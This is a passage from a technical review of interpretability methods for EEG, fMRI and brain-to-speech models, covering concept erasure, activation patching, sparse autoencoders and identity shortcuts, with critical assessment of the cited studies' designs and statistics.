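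Of the 63 features, 50 passed the test for use in all three models on at least two tasks. Seven more passed in all three models on only one task, and the other six never passed in all three. Erasure could also affect models with similar accuracy very differently. On sleep staging, CBraMod and CSBrain started at 0.78 and 0.79, but erasing a typical frequency feature lowered CBraMod's score by 0.30 and CSBrain's by only 0.04. CBraMod may depend more on frequency content, or it may just be more easily disrupted.

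The 648 positive results overstate the number of separate discoveries, because many of the features overlap. For example, the list includes the signal's variance, its standard deviation (the square root of the variance) and its root-mean-square amplitude, which equals the standard deviation when the signal is centred on zero. Erasing one of these will remove most of the others, so a model that relied on signal strength alone could pass all three tests. When the researchers grouped features that correlate above 0.8, the overall effect of each family of features barely changed, but the count of 648 includes every near-duplicate. In LaBraM's seizure detection, all 63 features counted as used, which makes it hard to tell which ones matter.

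The controls could also have been stricter. Only the random-subspace control could disqualify a feature, and any real drop larger than the random one was enough to pass it. The researchers recorded the results for shuffled pairings and noise targets but did not require features to beat them. The significance tests treated each stretch of EEG as an independent observation. The seizure-detection test set has 14,252 stretches, but the whole dataset comes from only 14 patients, so these tests probably overstate the evidence that a result holds for new patients.

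Some of the largest drops in score suggest a general breakdown rather than dependence on one feature. When LaBraM classified seizure types, erasing any one of six quite different features lowered its score from 0.700 to about 0.171, the largest drop in the audit. The six drops were most likely equal because the edited model gave the same answer to nearly every recording.

### The simplified eraser

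To save computation, the audit used a simplified eraser, the projection described above. Full LEACE makes the smallest possible change to the activity that still removes the linear trace. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) sets out, its formula is

h′ = h − Σ^{1/2} P Σ^{−1/2}(h − μ)

where Σ is the covariance of the activity with itself. The method first rescales the activity so that all units have equal variance and no correlation, then makes the projection P, then undoes the rescaling. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the simple projection is equivalent to LEACE when the activity has an average of zero and is already uncorrelated with equal variances. The units of a real network are usually correlated.

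For example, suppose one unit carries exactly z and a second carries 0.8z + 0.6e, where e is another property the model needs. The two properties are uncorrelated, and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

| | First unit | Second unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before erasure | z | 0.8z + 0.6e |
| After full LEACE | 0 | 0.6e |
| After the simple projection | −0.29e | 0.37e |

Both methods remove z completely, but the simple projection also weakens e in the second unit by about 40% and adds some of it to the first unit with the opposite sign. If a later layer takes input only from the second unit, part of the drop in performance will come from damage to e, and researchers will overestimate how much the model relied on z.

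The audit acknowledges that its results are evidence about the approximation. Rerunning it with full LEACE would be worthwhile and should take little compute, because each layer's activity is only 200 numbers per recording. The exception would be seizure-type classification, which has only 109 training recordings, too few to estimate the correlations between 200 units reliably.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that neither eraser removes information that only a nonlinear predictor can recover. The later layers of these models are nonlinear, so they might still reconstruct a feature after erasure. A model may therefore still use a feature in the "encoded only" group. The test data may also have been too limited to show the feature's effect. The audit does support the claim that these models rely heavily on information that EEG specialists already measure, or on something closely correlated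 with it. The paper adds that a model's reliance on a feature does not imply a biological mechanism.

### How much the known features explain

The audit also tests whether the features that a model uses are enough to match its performance. For each model and task, the researchers trained a simple classifier, a logistic regression, on the values of the features that counted as used. They trained another on the same number of columns of random noise, to show what a classifier scores with no information. The closure ratio is

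closure = (known features − random features) / (foundation model − random features)

If the foundation model scores 0.90, random features 0.50 and the known features 0.82, the ratio is (0.82 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.32 / 0.40 = 0.80, so the known features recover 80% of the model's advantage over random features. Across all 15 pairings of model and task, the ratio averaged 79.3%.

| Task | Foundation models' scores | Known features' scores | Average closure |
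| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depression | 0.98–1.00 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sleep stages | 0.78–0.79 | 0.74–0.75 | 0.94 |
| Seizure detection | 0.89–0.96 | 0.82–0.86 | 0.81 |
| Seizure type | 0.70–0.93 | 0.60–0.63 | 0.66 |
| Stress | 0.79–0.88 | 0.64–0.72 | 0.56 |

A high ratio does not show that the model and the simple classifier work the same way. Two classifiers can each get 82% of patients right but be wrong about different ones, and the ratio compares only their scores. For depression, five features that measure the power in each frequency band score 0.98 by themselves. When a task is this easy for a simple classifier, closure will be close to 1 whatever the foundation model does. Comparing the two sets of predictions patient by patient would be a better test.

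Which features are used also matters less than the averages suggest. When the researchers replaced the confirmed features with an equal number chosen at random from the list, closure fell by only 0.05 to 0.15. They report a fall for every pairing of model and task, including LaBraM on seizure detection. That result is puzzling because all 63 features on the list were confirmed for that pairing, so a random selection of 63 would be the same set.

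A low ratio is ambiguous too. Harder tasks may involve signal patterns that nobody has named yet or nonlinear combinations of known features, as the paper suggests, but the classifier trained on the known features may also just be poor. On seizure types, the five frequency-band features alone score 0.69, better than any classifier trained on the dozens of confirmed features. Using that score would raise LaBraM's closure on this task from 0.77 to about 0.98. The larger classifier probably overfitted, because it had more than 200 columns of data and only 109 training recordings. Researchers should check how much of the unexplained remainder goes away with a better classifier before looking for new brain signals in it.

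### Swapping activity between recordings

Activation patching takes internal activity from one run of a model and inserts it into another run. If the output changes, the inserted activity carried something that affects it. The method works best with pairs of inputs that differ in one known respect, which are hard to find in brain recordings. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes*, Maghsoudi and Mishra (2026) found a good source of such pairs in VocalMind, a dataset from one person with electrodes implanted deep in the brain. The participant spoke 100 Mandarin sentences aloud, mimed them silently and imagined saying them, twice each.

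The decoder passes the brain signal through a convolutional layer with 64 channels, which picks up short patterns. A recurrent network then combines information across the recording, and a final layer predicts a spectrogram, which shows the speech's energy at each frequency over time. The main score is the correlation between the predicted and real spectrograms. In their February study, Maghsoudi and Mishra replaced the whole output of the convolutional or recurrent layer with activity from another recording of the same sentence.

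| Recording given to the decoder | Activity swapped in | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vocalised | None | 0.752 |
| Imagined | None | 0.725 |
| Mimed | None | 0.569 |
| Imagined | Vocalised | 0.954 |
| Mimed | Vocalised | 0.954 |
| Imagined | Mimed | 0.534 |
| Vocalised | Imagined | 0.177 |

Maghsoudi and Mishra conclude that vocalised activity is sufficient for good decoding, and also necessary, because performance collapses without it. They attribute the gap between the modes mainly to how the decoder organises information rather than to the quality of the brain signals.

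The full swap can't support that conclusion. Everything after the swapped layer depends only on that layer's activity, so once the researchers replace all of it, the imagined recording has no influence on the output. The decoder is then decoding the vocalised recording, which is why imagined and mimed speech get identical scores. The improvement could be entirely due to a better brain signal in the vocalised recording.

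The paper does not explain why full swaps score so differently from ordinary decoding. A full swap from vocalised speech should match the vocalised baseline of 0.752, but it scores 0.954. A full swap from imagined speech should match the imagined baseline of 0.725, but it scores 0.177. One possible explanation is that the baselines come from separate decoders, each trained on one mode and tested on new recordings, while the swaps used a decoder trained on vocalised speech and tested on recordings it had already learned from. If so, the score of 0.177 mostly reflects how poorly a decoder trained on vocalised speech works on imagined speech.

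The researchers also blended the activity from two modes A and B instead of swapping it outright:

z(α) = (1 − α)z_A + αz_B

As α went from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, the quality of the output changed smoothly, with mimed speech between the other two modes. The change was nearly linear at the convolutional layer and less stable at the recurrent one. Maghsoudi and Mishra take this as evidence that the three modes lie on a shared continuum inside the decoder. The evidence is weak, because the network computes a continuous function, so a gradual change in its activity can't produce a sudden jump in its output. Fading a recording of a violin into one of a barking dog would also give smoothly changing scores, even though the two sounds are unrelated.

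### Finding where the transfer happens

Swapping part of a layer is more informative than swapping all of it, because the recipient's own activity still contributes.

| Part of the decoder swapped | Vocalised into imagined | Imagined into vocalised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional channels 1–16 | 0.576 | 0.940 |
| Channels 17–32 | 0.535 | 0.935 |
| Channels 33–48 | 0.659 | 0.932 |
| Channels 49–64 | 0.503 | 0.934 |
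| Recurrent activity, early third | 0.450 | 0.698 |
| Recurrent activity, middle third | 0.427 | 0.694 |
| Recurrent activity, late third | 0.402 | 0.686 |

The third group of 16 channels worked best when inserted into imagined speech. When the researchers slid a smaller window along the sequence in the recurrent network, steps 21 to 84 out of 256 gave the best results. But every partial swap into imagined speech scored below the unpatched imagined baseline of 0.725. In the reverse direction, replacing any group of 16 channels gave almost the same result, so no group was especially necessary. If speech tends to come early in each recording, the early window may have worked best simply because it contains more of the sentence.

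Maghsoudi and Mishra then used causal scrubbing to test whether these regions were enough by themselves. In causal scrubbing, researchers keep the part of the activity they think matters and replace the rest with activity from unrelated inputs. If they have chosen the right part, performance should hardly drop. Maghsoudi and Mishra kept the 16 channels or the time window from the donor's recording of the right sentence and took everything else from another randomly chosen recording. As a control, they kept random blocks of equal size instead.

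| What the researchers kept | Vocalised into imagined | Imagined into vocalised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything (full swap) | 0.954 | 0.177 |
| Chosen channels | 0.666 | 0.575 |
| Random channels | 0.564 | 0.575 |
| Chosen time window | 0.462 | 0.456 |
| Random time window | 0.398 | 0.460 |

With vocalised activity, the chosen channels beat random ones by about 0.10 and the chosen window by about 0.06. Both seem to carry more than their share of information about the sentence, though swapping either one scores well below the full swap. In the reverse direction, the chosen regions did no better than random ones on correlation but slightly better on a measure of spectral distortion. Oddly, keeping a quarter of the imagined activity scores much higher than keeping all of it, and the paper doesn't explain why.

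A control in which every channel came from the wrong sentence would make these figures easier to interpret. Speech has a typical distribution of energy across frequencies, so spectrograms of different sentences resemble each other to some extent. Some of the 0.564 for random channels would therefore probably remain in that control.

### Small groups of neurons

Maghsoudi, Mishra and Dutta used a clearer design in their September 2026 follow-up, *Mechanistic Interpretability Reveals Shared Causal Subspaces in Brain-to-Speech Decoders*. They trained a decoder on the target mode, tested it on held-out recordings, and reported how much each swap changed its score relative to the same decoder without patching. This avoids the main problem with the baselines in the first study. However, each sentence appears twice per mode, and the paper does not say whether both repetitions were always held out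 together. If they were not, the decoder may have trained on another recording of a sentence it was tested on.

Swapping any single neuron in the decoder (an artificial unit, not a brain cell) made little difference, changing the correlation by around 0.0001 on average. Swapping a small group of the most helpful neurons improved the decoding of mimed and imagined speech, especially when the donor was vocalised speech, but swapping more neurons eventually made it worse. No swap improved the decoding of vocalised speech.

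Maghsoudi and colleagues conclude that small groups of neurons carry the transfer and that extra neurons interfere. Part of this pattern may be due to the order in which they added neurons, from most to least helpful, because the curve would then probably rise and fall whenever some neurons help and others do harm. In the transfer from vocalised to mimed speech in the recurrent network, however, 94% of neurons helped at least slightly when swapped alone, so a fall there is better evidence that neurons interfere with one another.

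When the target was the same but the donor mode changed, the most helpful recurrent neurons overlapped five to eight times as much as chance would predict, while the most helpful convolutional neurons overlapped no more than chance. The recurrent network therefore seems to reuse some of the same neurons whichever mode the activity comes from, while the convolutional layer handles each mode more separately. Maghsoudi and colleagues suggest sharing the later part of a decoder between modes and adapting only the early part, which engineers could test directly. The researchers acknowledge that these results come from one participant and one decoder design, so they may not hold for other people or for decoders that use a language model.

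Knowing which neurons or channels matter also doesn't explain what they compute. Barez and colleagues note that a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism, and that an intervention can change behaviour through pathways the model doesn't normally use. Researchers use methods such as sparse autoencoders to investigate what the components compute.

Neither study shows that patching improves the decoding of imagined speech. The output improves because patching gives the decoder some of the information in a brain recording made while the person spoke aloud. That recording includes the brain's commands to the muscles and its response to the speaker's own voice. A person who can't speak can't provide one, so patching can't directly help them, though it may suggest better ways to train a decoder.

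Researchers could test what the patch contributes by taking the vocalised activity from a different sentence. If the output still improved, the swapped neurons would be supplying something general about vocalised speech, which a decoder could perhaps learn to produce from imagined speech. If the improvement disappeared, the patch would have been giving the decoder information about the correct sentence.

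## Sparse autoencoders on models of neural data

It can be hard to tell what the artificial neurons in a speech decoder compute by checking what makes each one respond, because a single neuron in a large network often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate these responses into variables called latents. Since 2025, they have tried this method on a decoder of mouse vision, EEG foundation models and human fMRI scans. The latents are often more selective than the original neurons, but there is much less evidence that the labels researchers give them are accurate.

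### Why one unit responds to several things

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis. A network can represent more features than it has units if each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a pattern of activity across several units.

Suppose a layer of an EEG model has two units but has to represent three features. A slow wave raises the first unit to 1, an eye blink raises the second to 1, and a seizure discharge raises both to 0.7. Each unit responds to two features, so neither can be labeled with just one. Later layers can still distinguish the features by the pattern across both units, as long as the features rarely occur together. A simultaneous slow wave and blink, each at strength 0.7, would produce the same activations as a seizure discharge.

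A sparse autoencoder searches for these directions. Researchers train it on one layer's activity while keeping the original model fixed. Its dictionary usually has more latents than the layer has units, but only a few can be active at once. In the example, a dictionary of three latents with one active at a time would reconstruct the activity best by giving each feature its own latent.

The studies of neural data mostly use the TopK version, which fixes the number of active latents at k. If x is the layer's activity and b is a learned offset, the encoder and decoder are

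z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The encoder scores every latent, keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction, a column of W_dec, by its score and adds the results together. Training minimises the reconstruction error

‖x − x̂‖²

Other versions add a penalty on the total size of the scores, which encourages sparsity without fixing how many latents are active. In both cases, the loss rewards only accurate reconstruction from a few latents, so researchers have to work out afterwards whether the latents correspond to anything they can name.

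### A decoder of mouse vision

In June 2025, Freeman and colleagues inserted a TopK autoencoder into POYO+, a model trained on optical recordings from 256 mice. They placed it just before the final layer, where POYO+ represents each moment as 64 numbers. The autoencoder had 192 latents, and the best version had 20 active at a time.

The decoder lost little accuracy with the autoencoder in place. It identified both the direction and the flicker rate of the striped patterns about 45% of the time without the autoencoder and above 40% of the time with it. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time for direction and 20% for flicker rate. For running speed, R² fell from about 0.57 to 0.52.

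The latents were also more selective than the original units. The median latent responded to 40% of the combinations of direction and flicker rate, compared with 90% for the original units. That is still 16 of the 40 combinations, while a latent that responded to one direction at every flicker rate would respond to only five. Freeman and colleagues inferred these responses from the decoder's confident predictions, which are sometimes wrong, so they show which predictions a latent is associated with rather than exactly what the mouse saw.

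Some of this selectivity comes from the method. At any moment, TopK sets 172 of the 192 latents to zero, so a typical latent will respond to fewer conditions than a unit that is always active, whether or not it represents anything. A useful control would be an autoencoder trained on POYO+ with random weights. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that sparse autoencoders can produce plausible-looking latents even from an untrained language model.

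The ablation experiments provide stronger evidence. Freeman and colleagues set the latents associated with one direction (0°) to zero and ran the rest of the decoder. Accuracy dropped substantially for that direction but hardly changed for the others. The result held across twelve separately trained autoencoders, so the decoder uses these latents to recognise that direction.

They also looked for latents associated with two types of inhibitory neuron, SST and VIP. POYO+ had never been trained to identify cell types, but a simple classifier could predict them from its activity. Removing the SST latents lowered the classifier's accuracy for SST neurons from 0.73 to 0.56 and did not significantly affect its accuracy for VIP neurons. Some of the remaining latents carried information about both types, which kept accuracy from falling further.

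The cell-type result shows less than the direction result. The classifier is a separate probe, so the drop in its accuracy shows which latents hold information about cell type, not whether POYO+ uses that information to predict what the mouse sees. Freeman and colleagues suggest that developers could remove sensitive information from a brain decoder this way. Because accuracy was still 0.56, a developer who needed to keep something private would want a more thorough method, such as concept erasure, and would have to check the result with several kinds of probe.

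The mouse visual cortex is well mapped, and its neurons are known to respond to the orientation of edges and stripes. If the autoencoder had found no latents for direction, researchers would therefore have had good reason to blame the autoencoder. Experimenters can also vary the direction and flicker rate of the stimulus independently, and they typically show each combination 15 times per session.

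Neither advantage carries over to human thought, because nobody can make a person have the same thought 15 times, or change its topic while keeping their mood, memories and attention exactly the same. A latent that matches no known concept might reflect an unknown feature of the mind or a flaw in the dictionary. Speech decoders would be a sensible next step, because researchers could check latents against words and phonemes. A limited search found no study that had trained a sparse autoencoder on a speech decoder.

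### Latents for clinical concepts

Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the method to SleepFM, REVE and LaBraM. They used recordings from 3,036 people and first fine-tuned each model to separate normal recordings from abnormal ones. The models scored between 0.94 and 0.95 on this task, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing a layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction lowered the scores by at most 0.017.

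The researchers then tested whether they could change one clinical concept without disturbing another. To make an abnormal recording look normal to the model, for example, they:

1. ranked the latents by how closely their directions matched the direction for abnormality;
2. set the top latents to their average values in normal recordings, changing more of them at each step;
3. used two fixed probes to measure how well abnormality and age could still be read from the activity;
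4. repeated the process with the latents in random order, as a control.

In SleepFM's second and third layers, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues could remove information about abnormality while mostly sparing information about age, and vice versa. In LaBraM's fourth layer, trying to remove age damaged information about abnormality just as much, which they call a "wrecking-ball" effect. REVE clearly represented abnormality, but they couldn't remove it selectively in any of its representative layers. They warn that changing a latent may cause wider damage even when it appears to respond to a single concept.

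They also trained a small network to turn the edited activity back into a frequency spectrum. In one example from SleepFM, they set 164 of 1,024 latents to their normal averages. The spectrum of a typical abnormal recording then lost its excess slow waves, regained its missing alpha rhythm (a strong rhythm at about 8 to 12 cycles per second) and moved into the normal range. A clinician can understand a spectrum much more easily than a list of latents. Changing all 1,024 latents would have reproduced the normal average by construction, so the informative result is that 16% of them were enough. It would help to know how many randomly chosen latents would do the same.

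All the concepts (abnormality, age, sex and two kinds of medication) came from the patients' records. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure "verifies rather than discovers", so it can't label a latent that tracks something the records don't include.

### When the larger edit wins

A common way to name a latent is to remove something from the input and see whether the latent's activity changes. In *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (September 2026), Cao, Li and Zhu found a serious problem with this method, which is that the latents may be responding to how much the input changed rather than to what the researcher removed.

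The researchers trained TopK autoencoders with 32 active latents on two EEG models, CBraMod and REVE, and on DINOv3, a vision model that received each recording as an image. They used three public datasets, in which people imagined movements, did mental arithmetic or imagined speaking. Examining early, middle and late layers gave 27 combinations of model, dataset and depth. For each combination, they removed the alpha band (8 to 12 Hz) and, separately, a control band of equal width (30 to 34 Hz).

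The response to an edit is the absolute change in how often each latent was active, averaged over all latents. Removing alpha changed the latents more than removing the control band in all 27 combinations, by a factor of 7.33 on average. This could easily suggest that the dictionaries had learned a great deal about alpha.

But EEG has much more power at low frequencies, so removing alpha also changes the recording more. Depending on the dataset, the change was 3.4 to 8.3 times as large as the change from removing the control band. Cao and colleagues therefore matched the two edits on every trial before measuring the latents. With x for the original recording and x′ for the edited one, the size of an edit is essentially

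D = ‖x − x′‖² / ‖x‖²

They kept the smaller edit as it was and mixed the larger one with the original recording. The edited recording gets a weight of

λ = √(D_small / D_large)

and the original gets 1 − λ. For example, if removing alpha gives a distortion of 0.64 and removing the control band gives 0.01, the weight is √(0.01 / 0.64) = 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125. The mixed recording is then 12.5% edited and 87.5% original. Its distortion is 0.125² × 0.64 = 0.01, the same as for the control band.

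After matching, the average ratio fell from 7.33 to 1.42. The median was 1.24, and the ratio was still above 1 for 19 of the 27 combinations. Averaging the paper's results over the three depths shows where the remaining difference came from.

| Model | Imagined movement | Mental arithmetic | Imagined speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBraMod | 1.12 | 1.02 | 2.10 |
| REVE | 1.62 | 1.46 | 2.36 |
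| DINOv3 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 1.39 |

The imagined-speech dataset accounts for about three quarters of the average excess over 1. Even DINOv3, which was trained on images rather than EEG, scores well above 1 on that dataset. Some of the remaining preference may therefore come from the recordings rather than from anything an EEG model learned about alpha. REVE is the best candidate for a real preference because it stayed above 1 in all nine of its combinations.

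In the matched test, the typical weight for the alpha edit was 0.12 for imagined movement, 0.15 for mental arithmetic and 0.36 for imagined speech. In the first two datasets, the test therefore measures the response to slightly weaker alpha rather than to its absence, and it could miss a latent that reacts only when alpha disappears. The responses were also tiny. On average, the share of time a latent was active changed by about 0.036 percentage points for alpha and 0.031 for the control band.

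Cao and colleagues show that dividing each full-strength response by the size of its edit is not a safe substitute for the matching, because the result depends on how size is measured. Dividing by the change in the waveform gives a ratio of 1.32, which still favours alpha, while dividing by the energy removed gives 0.28, which strongly favours the control band.

### From sensitivity to meaning

Cao and colleagues set out which claims each kind of evidence can support. From weakest to strongest, the claims are:

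| Claim | Evidence needed | Result for alpha |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity: the latents respond to the edit | Their activity changes after the edit | Found in all 27 combinations |
| Relative sensitivity: they respond more to this edit than to one other | A larger change than for a control edit of the same size | Found in 19 of 27 |
| Specificity: they respond to what the edit removed | A larger change than for a range of other edits of the same size | Not tested |
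| Meaning: a particular latent represents alpha | Independent evidence about that latent | Not established |

A single control band can't establish specificity, because the latents might respond just as much to the removal of 4 to 8 Hz or 13 to 17 Hz. The researchers compared six bands when they selected latents for another test, but they didn't match the sizes of those edits. An obvious next step would be to repeat that comparison with edits of matched size.

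The other test measured how the selected latents' activity varied with overall alpha power in unedited recordings. On average, they were slightly less active when alpha was strong (a correlation of −0.07), whereas simple alpha detectors would be more active. Ignoring the sign, their correlations with alpha averaged 0.14, compared with 0.10 for other latents with similar overall activity. This suggests some connection with alpha, but calling them "alpha latents" would be misleading. Some might track alpha in one part of the head or in short bursts, which a measure of overall alpha power would miss.

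TopK is another complication because it keeps exactly 32 latents active at a time, so when one switches off, another switches on. Part of the response to an edit may come from latents near the cutoff replacing one another, even if no latent consistently follows alpha.

The figures are also provisional. The test sets contained two people for imagined movement, four for mental arithmetic and 15 for imagined speech, and nearly all the matched results came from one trained autoencoder per combination. Still, the fall from 7.33 to 1.42 is large enough that studies of other brain models should report the size of their edits. This probably applies to language models too, since deleting a whole phrase is a much larger edit than deleting a comma, although Cao and colleagues did not test a language model.

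### Matching latents to human scans

Another way to name latents is to compare them with brain regions whose functions are already known. In *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (June 2025) trained autoencoders on every layer of six vision models and compared the latents with fMRI recordings of eight people looking at thousands of photographs. For each voxel, they picked the latent whose activity across the photographs was most similar to the voxel's response.

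The best match for any voxel had a similarity of 0.76, but the average voxel's best match was only about 0.24. This measure works like a correlation, so 0.24 corresponds to about 6% of a voxel's variance. A rough calculation suggests that chance alone would produce a best match of only about 0.05, given 9,000 photographs and several hundred thousand latents to choose from. A conventional encoding model, which combines many of a vision model's features, averaged about 0.34, so a single latent does fairly well by comparison.

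Many of the matches make sense. The latents closest to face-selective areas responded most to photographs of faces, and those closest to a scene-selective area responded to scenes. But a latent and a brain area can have similar activity without representing the same thing, because different features often occur together. A text model's letter counts can predict auditory cortex for the same reason. Faces usually appear with bodies, and the latents matched to face and body areas had similar maps across the cortex. The latent closest to a food-selective area also resembled early visual cortex. Mao and colleagues take this to mean that recognising food relies heavily on low-level visual information, but the resemblance may arise because photographs of food share colours and textures.

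In each of their three multimodal models, Zhang and colleagues found 184 to 190 latents whose activity followed that of large brain networks. They first averaged four people's scans, which reduces noise but leaves unclear whether the matches hold for each person.

In *BrainExplore*, Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the fMRI scans themselves. They divided the visual cortex of eight people into regions and decomposed each region's activity into patterns. An AI model then described the photographs that most strongly activated each pattern, and the researchers checked the description against photographs they had set aside. They found many patterns, including ones for surfing, open mouths, tooth brushing and stone architecture.

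Wasserman and colleagues tested about 1,300 concepts and counted how many had a well-matched pattern. On average, the autoencoders found 104 concepts per person, compared with 42 for individual voxels and 11 for independent component analysis (ICA), an older method. When the researchers added an encoding model's predicted responses to another 120,000 photographs, the autoencoders found 219 and ICA found 207. The autoencoders' large advantage therefore depended partly on how little real data ICA had, though they kept a clearer lead under a stricter threshold (51 concepts to 34).

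The photographs also limit how reliable these names are. A pattern named "frisbee" might instead respond to outstretched arms on a green lawn, and only new photographs that show one without the other could settle which it is. Wasserman and colleagues say that confirming their findings will require targeted experiments.

### Would another run find the same latents?

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers. If different starting numbers produce different latents, a name may describe one training run and not the model. Gerasimov and colleagues measured this in GPT-2, a language model, by training 96 autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. For each latent in one run, they calculated

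stability = (other runs with a similar latent) / (all other runs)

Two latents counted as similar if the cosine of the angle between their directions was at least 0.7. The average stability was about 0.75. Many latents reappeared in almost every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few were in between.

The unstable latents mattered less individually. Removing them had little effect on the reconstruction or on GPT-2's predictions, and they tended to respond to things like word fragments and punctuation. As a group, however, they covered much the same region of the model's activity in every run, and the autoencoders seem to divide up that region differently each time. A researcher could then be fairly confident that the region matters, but couldn't say that any single latent in it is a real unit of the model.

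These figures may not apply to models of brain data, which usually have far fewer recordings to learn from. Freeman and colleagues found that their main results held across eight or twelve autoencoders, but they tested groups of latents and did not report how often individual ones reappeared. Cao and colleagues trained three autoencoders in a few cases, but did not repeat the matched comparison with them. Training and comparing several autoencoders should take little compute, since these models often represent each moment with only a few hundred numbers.

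Gerasimov and colleagues also suggest improving stability by building a new dictionary from the latents that reappear most often across many runs. Their dictionary reconstructed GPT-2's activity about as well as a normal one. With clinical data, this method could discard useful latents. Unstable latents were active less than half as often as stable ones, and in a hospital recording a rarely active latent might be the one that responds to an unusual kind of seizure.

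A dictionary for human brain data should also generalize across people. Wasserman and colleagues measured how much the concepts they found in a brain region overlapped between participants, and tested whether the overlaps were significantly above a chance baseline.

| Region | Two people | Four people | All eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extrastriate body area (bodies and actions) | 0.84* | 0.72* | 0.61* |
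| Occipital place area (places) | 0.80* | 0.66* | 0.55* |
| Fusiform face area (faces) | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.42* |
| Retrosplenial cortex (places) | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.35 |

For the face area, an overlap of 0.73 between two people was not significantly better than chance. The table also compares only the names of concepts, not the patterns behind them, so two people could each have a pattern called "surfing" that responds to waves in one person and to people balancing in the other. A stricter test would name each pattern using some participants' scans, find the corresponding pattern in people left out of the naming, and check whether the name predicts their responses to new photographs.

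## Detecting reliance on identity, eye movements and other shortcuts

Differences between people cause problems for whole models as well as for individual latents. An EEG electrode picks up any voltage that reaches the scalp, and much of it is unrelated to what a researcher wants to decode. A model that relies on these unrelated signals can still score well, sometimes even on people outside its training data.

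### What else an electrode records

Each eye has a small voltage between its front and back, so a glance to one side changes the readings on the forehead. Frowning or clenching the jaw adds muscle activity, and every heartbeat adds a pulse, strongest at the electrodes nearest the heart. The readings also depend on the equipment. *Beyond Accuracy* mentions electrodes whose contact with the skin drifts, gel that dries out and channels that fail. If one clinic recorded all the patients and another all the healthy volunteers, a model could learn to tell the clinics' amplifiers apart.

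Other signals are stable traits of the person. EEG power falls smoothly as frequency rises, and researchers describe this decline, the aperiodic background, separately from the rhythms that stand out above it:

log₁₀ P(f) = b − χ·log₁₀ f + peaks

Here P(f) is the power at frequency f, b is the overall level, and χ is the steepness of the decline. Earlier studies found that the background differs between people but stays fairly stable across each person's sessions, so it can help identify them.

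Any of these signals can become a shortcut, a property that predicts the right answer in the dataset but is not the property of interest. Letter count became one for language models predicting auditory cortex activity.

### Recognising the patient instead of the illness

Suppose a dataset contains 100 short EEG clips from each of 20 people, ten of whom have depression. A developer trains a classifier on a random 80% of the clips and tests it on the rest, so every person in the test set is also in the training set. A classifier that has learned nothing about depression, but recognises the person 95% of the time, can simply look up that person's diagnosis. When it mistakes someone for one of the other 19 people, nine of those 19 still have the right diagnosis, so its accuracy is

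0.95 + 0.05 × 9/19 ≈ 0.97

If the developer instead keeps every clip from some people out of training, the classifier has not learned their labels and can only match each of them to the most similar person in the training set. Its accuracy will drop to about 50%, as long as that similarity is unrelated to depression.

In *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, Lin, Wu and Jung (2026) re-examine an earlier group's result. That group had fine-tuned a foundation model to detect chronic stress and reported a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 0.90. The dataset had 70 recordings of 17 people, 14 of whom had the same label in every recording, and the same people appeared in training and testing. When Lin and colleagues split the data by person, three foundation models scored between 0.43 and 0.50, no better than guessing. The change in split may not explain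 the whole gap, because 0.90 was the best result from four random splits (the worst was 0.67), and Lin and colleagues did not tune the models' settings for this dataset.

Splitting the data by person is necessary but not enough. If the people with depression are mostly older than those without it, a model that only estimates age will also do well on new people from the same dataset, but it would fail in a clinic where both groups are the same age. Lin and colleagues call this ambiguity the Identity Trap.

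### How much of a model's activity reflects identity

Lin and colleagues examined LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE on four datasets. They chose datasets that differ in whether a person's label can change and in whether earlier research had established an EEG marker that holds across people.

| What the model has to distinguish | People | Can a person's label change? | Established marker? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
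| Mental arithmetic and rest | 36 | Yes | Yes |
| Alzheimer's disease and healthy ageing | 65 | No | Yes |
| Sleep deprivation and normal sleep | 36 | Yes | No |
| High and low stress | 17 | For 3 of the 17 | No |

For each of the 12 pairings of model and dataset, they calculated

identity share = (variation between people's average activity) / (total variation in activity)

Before fine-tuning, identity accounted for 18 to 59% of the variation, at least 13 times as much as in random numbers of the same size, while the label accounted for 0.5 to 6.6%. Fine-tuning raised identity's share in all 12 pairings, by 10 to 63 percentage points, but it beat a linear classifier on the frozen model in only three. The label's share rose by 0.6 to 8.4 points in the six pairings with an established marker and changed little in the other six.

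Some of the rise in the identity share may come from the analysis. In a related test, Lin and colleagues pooled results from five separately fine-tuned copies of each model, with each copy tested on different people. If they calculated the identity share in the same way, differences between the copies would look like differences between people.

They then erased identity from the frozen models' activity with full LEACE, after which a linear probe could recognise people no better than chance. On the arithmetic dataset, the erasure improved accuracy by 12 points for LaBraM, 6 for CBraMod and 7 for REVE. Everyone in that dataset both rested and did arithmetic, so knowing who someone is doesn't help tell the two conditions apart, and differences between people only make this harder.

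The same test is useless when each person's diagnosis is fixed. Having Alzheimer's disease is then one of the differences between people, so erasing identity also erases the diagnosis. The test therefore can't detect reliance on identity in the datasets where that shortcut is most worrying.

### Identity and the aperiodic background

Lin and colleagues also asked whether the models encode identity and the aperiodic background along the same internal directions. They fitted the background for each channel and divided it out of the recording, without changing the phase of any frequency. They ran the edited recordings through each model and measured how well a probe could still recognise people. As a control, they removed the peaks instead.

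| Model | People identified correctly | Change without the background | Change without the peaks |
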